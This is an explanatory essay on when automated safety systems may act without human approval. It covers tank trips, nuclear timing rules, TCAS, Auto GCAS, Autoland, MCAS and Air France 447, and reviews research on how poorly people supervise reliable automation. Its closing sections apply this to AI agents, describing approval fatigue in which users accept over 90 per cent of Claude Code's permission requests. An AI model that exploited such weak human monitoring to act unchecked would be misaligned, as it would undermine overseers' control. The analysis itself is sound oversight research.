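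PSLG prefers to judge each installation separately. In one of its examples, a company allows five minutes between the alarm and a complete stop of the flow, and two minutes for the automatic trip. In another, a company without a trip timed its staff in emergency exercises and then adopted a cautious ten minutes for every tank. Timed exercises are better evidence than a general rule, if the company also considers the newest operator on the shift. PSLG observes that analysts often find the right response obvious and therefore allow too little time for it.

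The operator of the slow-filling tank in the previous section has about 24 minutes to respond, which meets all of these minimums. The operator's response therefore counts as a valid layer, but by the calculation above, the tank still needs a trip as a backup.

### The first half hour at a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators are stricter. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to cope with a fault for about 30 minutes before safety depends on operator action. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what has happened. The 30 minutes is a design rule, meant to make companies build safety systems large enough that nobody has to hurry. ONR acknowledges that it did not derive the figure from an analysis of how long operators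 need.

Time is counted from when operators in the control room learn that a safety system is needed. If they would take 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and six to act, the safety case (the structured argument that the plant is safe enough) must still assume that they start acting no earlier than minute 30 and finish at minute 36, so the automatic systems must last at least 36 minutes without them. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the automatic systems must last at least 46.

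The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, whose members include Germany's regulator, uses the same 30 minutes for reactors but counts from the initiating event. German designers have long followed a similar 30-minute rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The American approach varied the time with the type of fault. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures from the 1994 edition of the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which drew on tests in reactor simulators. The action time in the table assumes that the operator has to work a single control, and each further control adds a minute.

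| How often the fault is likely at one reactor | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |

These are minimum times the design must provide before a company may count on the operator, not targets for how fast operators should work. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean reactor designer, consider a flat 30 minutes too cautious for common faults. For a break in one particular pipe, the American reactor on which the Korean plants were modelled was allowed to count on operators after ten minutes, while the Korean analyses assumed 30. The figures may have changed since. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear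 Power Plants* (2024), has a new title and covers methods for calculating and validating the time each action needs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered requiring more automation. In 1982 it estimated the benefit by assuming that automatic safety controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first phase and once in 1,000 later. It described the uncertainties in this estimate as very large. According to its *Item B-17*, the NRC closed the question in 2000 without any new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

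ONR allows exceptions where the fault and the remedy are both simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm can be expected to react in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls and the right action is always to stop. Companies can also justify a shorter time at older plants that they cannot reasonably modify.

During the 30 minutes, operators can start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly to a real demand. The automatic system therefore acts first and notifies the operator, who has no veto. ONR reasons that a confused operator in the first minutes of an accident is more likely to cancel a correct action than to catch a wrong one.

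### Buncefield, 2005

The gauge, alarms and automatic cut-off at the Buncefield depot all failed on the same night. At about 19:00 on 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began to receive petrol from a pipeline at 550 cubic metres an hour. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that the gauge showed an unchanging level from around 03:00 the next morning. By 05:20, when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had flowed in since the gauge stopped changing.

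The depot's level alarms took their signal from that gauge, so they stayed silent. The gauge system could also raise an alarm if the level's actual movement differed from the movement the operator had entered. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, nobody had set this function up correctly for Tank 912. The last safeguard, an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the delivery automatically, was inoperable. BTW Media explains that failing to fit a padlock correctly after a test could leave the switch disabled.

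Petrol began to escape from the roof at about 05:37, and the vapour cloud exploded shortly after 06:00. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people and caused over $1.6 billion of damage.

A layer-of-protection analysis would have counted only one of the tank's several safeguards, the switch, because the stuck gauge was the initiating event and also disabled the alarms. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since the depot serviced the tank that August, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). If a gauge stuck unnoticed during ten deliveries a year, even a working switch with a PFD of 0.01 would allow an overflow about once in ten years. A company that dismisses a recurring fault as a nuisance because the trip should catch it therefore reduces the protection that the trip provides.

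The padlock shows that testing can itself disable a safeguard. A test has to end with a check that the equipment is back in service, or the company may have a good test record for a trip that no longer works.

PSLG's later guidance for large petrol tanks addresses these failures. It sets SIL 1 as the minimum for overfill protection and prefers an automatic system that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The system should still prevent overfilling if the power fails. PSLG also suggests an alarm that sounds when the gauge reading conflicts with the trip's sensor, which could have revealed the stuck gauge hours before the tank was full.

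### The price of a false trip

Automatic trips are much more reliable than people, but the main objection to putting one on everything is that they also act when nothing is wrong. If a faulty sensor gives a high reading for a half-empty tank, the trip will still stop the delivery. Engineers call this a spurious trip.

exida estimates that a trip at an oil refinery can easily cost more than $1 million an hour in lost production. If a trip shuts a refinery down for a day and does so falsely once in ten years, it costs about $2.4 million a year on average. The shutdown can also be dangerous in itself, as with the pressure surge from a valve that closes too fast.

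In the worked calculation, the gauge fails once in ten years and the operator deals with nine out of ten failures, so the trip is needed only once in a century. If it also trips falsely once in ten years, about ten of every eleven trips will be false. Staff who have seen only false trips may well start to see the trip as the problem and look for a way to bypass it. PSLG therefore accepts overrides on a trip's sensors only where the company can justify them, and rejects overrides on the valves altogether.

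Extra sensors can reduce either missed trips or false trips, depending on how many must agree. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of real high levels and gives one false high reading every ten years, and the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Real high levels missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | One in 5 years |
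| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | Very rare |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | Very rare, if staff repair faults promptly |

With two sensors, the company has to choose between more false trips and more missed trips. In an example from Bridges and colleagues, a storage site closes the inlet valve only when both level sensors agree, which prevents some needless interruptions to production but makes missed trips more likely. Three sensors limit both kinds of error but cost more to buy and maintain.

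A good alarm also reduces shutdowns. It gives the operator a chance to prevent a real trip by diverting the flow, or to recognise a false reading before anyone acts on it. These benefits justify giving the operator a chance to act before the trip, but they don't justify making the trip wait for the operator's approval, because its probability of failure on demand (PFD) would then include the chance that the operator does not answer.

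### A known safe state

The machines in this section act alone only under narrow conditions. A plant has few trips compared with its thousands of readings. Each trip has fixed logic, and technicians test it on a schedule. Most importantly, each trip moves the plant to a known safe state, which engineers have established in advance is safe whatever caused the trip, so there is no choice of remedy to get wrong. For the petrol tank, this state is a closed inlet valve and no flow.

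The safe state is easiest to reach when the machine only has to take something away. HSE's examples are isolating a plant and removing its power. Engineers can then design the valve to close if the electricity fails, so that the most likely breakdown also leads to safety. Other processes stay dangerous after shutdown. A chemical reaction may keep producing heat and need an injection of inhibitor, a substance that slows it down, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it has shut down. The trip then has to start something and keep it going, so it depends on pumps, power and water. HSE counts these as part of the protective system and expects them to be correspondingly reliable.

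A plant in its safe state is usually not producing anything, so someone eventually has to restart it. Restarting, unlike stopping, requires knowing why the trip happened and whether the fault is still there. HSE holds that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. PSLG rules out automatic resetting of the valves that stop the flow into a petrol tank, so a delivery can be stopped automatically, but a person has to find the cause before it resumes.

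## When does an aircraft act without its pilots?

A few aircraft systems act without the pilots, mainly when the pilots have almost no time left to respond or may be unconscious. For most problems, the aircraft alerts the pilots and leaves the response to them. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so a machine that takes over must do much more than switch something off.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

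The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sorts cockpit alerts in airliners and other large aircraft into three tiers, based on how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same tiers in its own rule, CS-25.1322.

| Tier | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Typical example |
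|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Engine fire |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow | Loss of one hydraulic system |
| Advisory | Yes, with less urgency | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green | Fault in a backup component |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Pilots may silence them. The control for suppressing a faulty alert that is distracting the crew must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by reflex, and the cockpit must show clearly while the alert is suppressed.

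An advisory may need no response, so it would not count as an alarm in a process plant. Even in aviation, though, conditions the crew need not know about should not trigger an alert, as the FAA explained when it proposed the current wording in 2009.

All three tiers assume that a pilot will respond, so permission for a machine to act has to come from another rule.

### How rare must a failure be?

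That rule is 25.1309, which limits how often a failure may happen according to its severity. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended it to standardise the criteria for different systems, including flight controls. The rule uses words such as "remote" (copy at CustomsMobile), and regulators' guidance assigns numbers to them. Small aircraft have looser limits. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA, gives the limits for the lightest single-engine class.

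| Severity | What the failure could do | Rule for large aircraft | Limit per flight hour, large aircraft | Limit per flight hour, lightest aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous | Leave the crew unable to cope reliably, or kill a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
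| Catastrophic | Kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

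A fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 30 million flight hours a year. Across that fleet, a failure at the limit for its severity would happen 300 times a year if it was major, three times a year if hazardous and once in 33 years if catastrophic.

Engineers have to judge how severe a failure is before they can look up its limit, and that judgement depends partly on what they expect the pilots to do. A failure may count as major if the crew will reliably correct it within seconds, but the same failure can count as catastrophic, with a limit 10,000 times stricter, if they might not.

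### TCAS decides and the pilot flies

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) finds nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, radios that report altitude. If another aircraft is getting too close, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", which is an order, despite its name, to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed immediately. LeClair and colleagues report that the order comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and that FAA guidance assumes the pilot reacts within five seconds. TCAS therefore detects and diagnoses the conflict and decides on the response, but a pilot usually carries it out.

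When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and the orders come 30 seconds before they would meet. If both pilots take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft moves 625 feet in the remaining 25 seconds, and they pass 1,250 feet apart vertically. If one pilot goes the wrong way at the same rate, the two aircraft stay at the same altitude as each other.

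On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was alone and covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS orders and repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders began, and all 71 people on board died.

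German investigators found that the Tupolev crew's documents were contradictory. One treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an addition. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller's instruction contradicts it. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take priority over TCAS.

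Choosing TCAS over the controller makes sense because TCAS has more recent altitude data and has already coordinated with the other aircraft. A controller can see more of the surrounding traffic but needs time to speak and hear a reply.

Some pilots still respond late, too strongly or in the wrong direction, so on some Airbus types the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. The pilots watch and can disconnect the autopilot. This changes only who flies the manoeuvre, because the pilots were already required to comply.

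### A last-second pull-up

Crashing a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Often the pilot has become disoriented or fainted in a hard turn. The US Air Force tried six warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots switched off systems that warned them too early.

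The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists its three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing a crash comes last because a system that endangered healthy pilots or disrupted their missions would be switched off.

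Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery. If that path is about to touch the ground, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

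To decide when Auto GCAS should intervene, its developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own limit. The pilots did not like to leave themselves less than about 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain in which a recovery could still begin. An alert pilot would have acted already, so few interventions feel premature. This time limit is a delegation threshold, a stated condition beyond which a machine may act without approval. It is based on time remaining rather than altitude because, in a steep, fast dive, intervening at a fixed altitude might be too late.

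Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as an intervention approaches. The pilot can override the system or pull harder than it does, and the first pilot it saved pulled harder. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also worried that a pilot could use the arrows to judge how low it is possible to fly, and take more risks.

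Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the system completed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is below about one in 560, with 95 per cent confidence. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each organisation last counted.

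One failure in 560 would be unacceptable for an airliner's flight controls, but it may be acceptable for Auto GCAS because the system acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain. LeClair and colleagues, who propose a version for light aircraft, compare such systems by their risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system and has ten with it: five of a kind it cannot prevent, three it tries and fails to prevent, and two it causes. The risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1.

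Their proposed limits allow the system to fail to clear the ground once per 1,000 flight hours, but to create a new collision risk only one-tenth as often near airports and one-hundredth as often in cruise. They borrowed these figures from TCAS, for which the FAA had already relaxed its usual limits. They also suggest intervening earlier than on a fighter, with four to ten seconds left, because a disoriented private pilot needs longer to recover than an attentive test pilot.

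### Autoland and a conscious crew

Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports more than 2,000 equipped aircraft, mostly types that one person can fly. A passenger can start Autoland with a button. It also starts automatically if the flight becomes unstable, if the pilot does nothing for a long time, or if the cabin loses pressure. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate function first lowers the aircraft, by default to 15,000 feet.

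When Garmin's emergency landing system activates automatically, pilots can cancel it before it takes control. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, gives the delay as two minutes, compared with at most ten seconds when someone presses the button to activate it. Pilots can also cancel it after it takes control, using the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

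Once in control, Autoland chooses an airport, announces its plan by radio and flies straight for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. It then flies to the runway, lands and brakes to a stop. It cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or abandon the approach if something is blocking the runway.

These limits are easier to accept when nobody else can land the aircraft. The Air Current reports that Garmin assumed an incapacitated crew in its safety case, which allowed it to certify Autoland below the one-in-a-billion standard. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, calls such an emergency "post-catastrophic".

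Autoland's first use in a real emergency did not fit that assumption. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. The emergency systems engaged automatically, and the pilots let them continue. Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The FAA confirmed the activation in a statement to ABC News (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025).

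AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports the explanation given by Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the flight. The aircraft was in cloud and ice above mountains, and the crew did not know why it had lost pressure. The company also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

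Whether the King Air's crew were right to let Autoland land the aircraft depends on how likely they were to make a mistake themselves. Suppose Autoland fails once in 1,000 landings. If the only pilot is unconscious, using it reduces the risk of death from near certainty to 0.1 per cent. If a healthy crew would crash once in 100,000 landings, using it makes the landing a hundred times more dangerous. The King Air's crew were somewhere between these cases, since a faulty mask or a rushed approach in ice could have made them much less reliable than usual. They could also have taken over from Autoland if necessary.

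The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The company relied on the captain's legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency. The FAA told The Air Current it was investigating the deployment, and Straub said Garmin was learning from it.

The all-or-nothing design made it harder for the crew to supervise Autoland. Another pilot recorded them explaining that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone replied that changing it would require cancelling Autoland. The crew were in much the same position as an "observer" who can only switch an AI agent off. The Air Current also notes that the manual did not tell pilots that Autoland cannot go around for another attempt. If the landing had gone wrong, the crew would almost certainly have taken the blame, even though they had too little information to supervise the system.

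### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because its new engines made the nose rise too easily when the wing met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor showed that angle getting too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

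Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim system, in normal flight as a major failure. The rule that no single failure may be the cause applies to catastrophic failures, so MCAS was allowed to rely on a single sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. US congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

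A rough calculation shows how much depended on 737 MAX pilots, whom Boeing had not told that MCAS existed. Suppose the sensor falsely reads high once in 100,000 flight hours, right at the limit for a major failure. If pilots fail to recover one time in 100, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million flight hours. That is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, pilots could fail only once in 10,000 activations. HSE's limit for even the best-prepared plant operators is one failure in 100.

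On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, but MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, so there was no effective limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in total.

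The false reading also made the control column shake and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not these other effects, so the test pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than the crews.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. On the flight before Lion Air 610, a third pilot in the cockpit of the same aircraft helped the crew work this out, and they landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the switches on 10 March 2019, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace the motor. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

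The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the accidents that engineers must consider the crashes a safety system could cause, as well as show that it prevents crashes.

### Air France 447

Automation can also cause trouble by stopping. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected, as Airbus had designed it to do. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which is when a wing loses much of its lift.

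The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two pilots at the controls suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators found that the airspeed readings on flight 447 had been wrong for only about a minute. Other crews had experienced the same fault and carried on safely. The pilots of flight 447 never recognised the stall, even though a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data used to trigger it. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning returned.

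### Why some of these systems worked

All of the systems that took control had an override, so having one cannot explain the difference. Pilots can override Auto GCAS by pulling harder on the stick they are already holding. To override MCAS permanently, pilots had to identify the fault, find two switches and then turn a wheel that might not move.

How much time pilots need depends on what they must do with it. Five seconds can be enough to follow a TCAS order because the order is simple and pilots practise following it, but four seconds was too little to respond to MCAS because pilots first had to work out what was wrong. The crew of flight 447 had minutes but did not diagnose the problem correctly in that time.

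Multiple sensors help only if they do not fail together. The Airbus had three speed probes, and ice affected more than one at once. The machine also needs a safe response when its sensors disagree. The new MCAS can switch off because an aircraft in normal flight does not need it, but when an autopilot switches off, a pilot must take over immediately.

Auto GCAS limits this problem by acting briefly and returning control only when the aircraft is climbing away from danger. MCAS intervened repeatedly, and the Airbus autopilot handed control to the pilots while the aircraft was still in trouble.

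Which automated system takes precedence remains unsettled in at least one case. Autoland does not respond to orders from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, so in an emergency an aircraft under Autoland may continue towards another aircraft despite an order to avoid it. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that the other crew may then receive a reversed order, for example to descend after they have started to climb.

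## How well do people supervise automation that usually works?

Most experiments find that people supervise reliable automation poorly. They check it less as they come to trust it, and when it fails they often do worse than people who were doing more of the work themselves. The crew of Air France 447, who suddenly had to fly by hand, are a well-known example. Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory results apply to trained professionals. The question also matters for AI agents, because many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions.

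### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers often consider people unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually the operator also has to watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong.

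Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too. People build it mainly by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

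The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly does not have that time, and neither does an on-call engineer woken by an alert. People usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had little practice.

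Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and people stop checking alarms that have worked for a long time. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

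Bainbridge's last and most ambitious argument concerns companies that install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then ask a person to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule because checking a decision can be much easier than making it. An engineer who could not have found the cause of a memory fault can still see that the proposed fix would delete a customer database. The argument is stronger for decisions that are fast, numerous or based on more data than a person can read.

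Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, as at the petrol tank, and does not conclude that companies should automate less. The problem is worst in systems that have to keep running, such as an aircraft or a web service. Automation can also hide a developing fault in these systems by compensating for it. For example, if a scheduler restarts a leaking program every night, the service stays healthy, but the engineers may not learn about the leak until it is fast enough to fill the program's memory in an hour.

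### The higher they are, the harder they fall

Researchers later named the trade-off between better routine performance and worse failures the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, such as analysing information, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action.

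The experiments measured different things, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
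| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Six experiments found that more automation lowered workload, two found that it raised workload, and four found no difference. The correlations measure only how consistent an effect was, not how many extra seconds or mistakes it caused.

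The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. People who choose the action themselves probably stay better informed and can carry on if the automation stops. But only two of the experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence that the trade-off sharpens at exactly this point.

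For incident response, this suggests that an AI agent harms an engineer's readiness less if it diagnoses the fault and lets the engineer choose the remedy than if it does both. Requiring the engineer's approval before the agent acts has the same drawback, because the agent still chooses the remedy.

### Nuclear crews who did not get worse

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, but their workload and handling of failures did not change measurably.

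The result is consistent with earlier doubts about such models from Jamieson and Skraaning, who argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection was that the support system never failed. A valve in the plant did, and it would not be surprising if working automation helped a crew deal with that. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

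The measure of awareness was also disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning asked the operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews rated themselves as more "out of the loop" as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight.

The objection about the valve is convincing, but it also limits when the lumberjack effect applies. The nuclear crews' results are more relevant when the automation keeps working during an incident, and the laboratory results are more relevant when the automation is part of the incident. These cases are not always easy to tell apart in practice. MCAS on the 737 MAX, for example, worked as designed on a false sensor reading. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Research on drivers who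 supervise partly automated cars is also unsettled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier studies of workload and attention to the road as mixed.

### Trusting an aid too much or too little

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on these two common mistakes. Complacency means checking the automation too little. It appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete for their attention. An operator managing three deliveries, for example, might neglect the one under automatic control. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it.

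Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because an imperfect aid gave no warning, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. For example, an on-call engineer might roll back a release because the software identified it as the cause, even though the error graph shows that the trouble began an hour before the release. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore cannot fix poor oversight just by adding a second reviewer or telling people to be careful.

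People can also trust an aid too little. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish "misuse", which is relying on automation too much, from "disuse", which is relying on it too little. They warn that people differ so much that it is hard to predict how someone will use automation. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants looked for a signal with help from a fairly accurate aid that showed a confidence level for its advice. They used the advice so inefficiently that they gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from working together.

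People would do better without an aid if its reliability is below around 0.75, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on work by Wickens and Dixon (2007), but they may keep depending on it anyway. Above that threshold, an aid that is more reliable than the person improves their joint performance, though usually by less than if the person had followed it every time.

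### A 95 per cent accurate detector with mostly false alarms

The threshold of 0.75 is hard to apply to rare faults, because a detector can be right in nearly all its checks even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose software checks the copies of a web service 10,000 times, and a copy is faulty in 1 per cent of the checks. The software detects 95 per cent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the checks on healthy copies.

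| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The detector is right in 95 per cent of all checks, but only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real. When it does not sound, it is right 99.95 per cent of the time. A broken detector that never sounded would be right in 99 per cent of checks, so a single accuracy figure means little here.

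Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the detector found every fault, only 17 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the original detector's false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise its share of real alarms to 66 per cent. The share also rises when faults are more common. If a bad release means that 10 per cent of checks involve a real fault, 68 per cent of the original detector's alarms are real. An engineer who has learned to dismiss alarms on quiet days may be slow to believe them after such a release.

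Researchers separate two kinds of trust in a detector. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means not worrying when it is silent. False alarms lower compliance, so people respond late or not at all. Misses lower reliance, so people start checking the raw readings themselves, which takes time from other work. With the detector above, an engineer should treat an alarm as a reason to look, not proof of a fault, but can safely rely on its silence. But in experiments, false alarms have lowered people's reliance as well as their compliance, while misses affected only reliance.

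False alarms therefore do more harm than wasting the time it takes to dismiss them. Even when each one is quick to dismiss, they can teach staff to dismiss real alarms too.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

A system that requires approval before every action is like a detector that sounds an alarm at every check. It flags every dangerous action, but if one action in a hundred is dangerous, 99 out of 100 approval requests are false alarms. The reviewer has to spot the one dangerous action, and Bainbridge thought people could not do this kind of monitoring.

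Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97 per cent.

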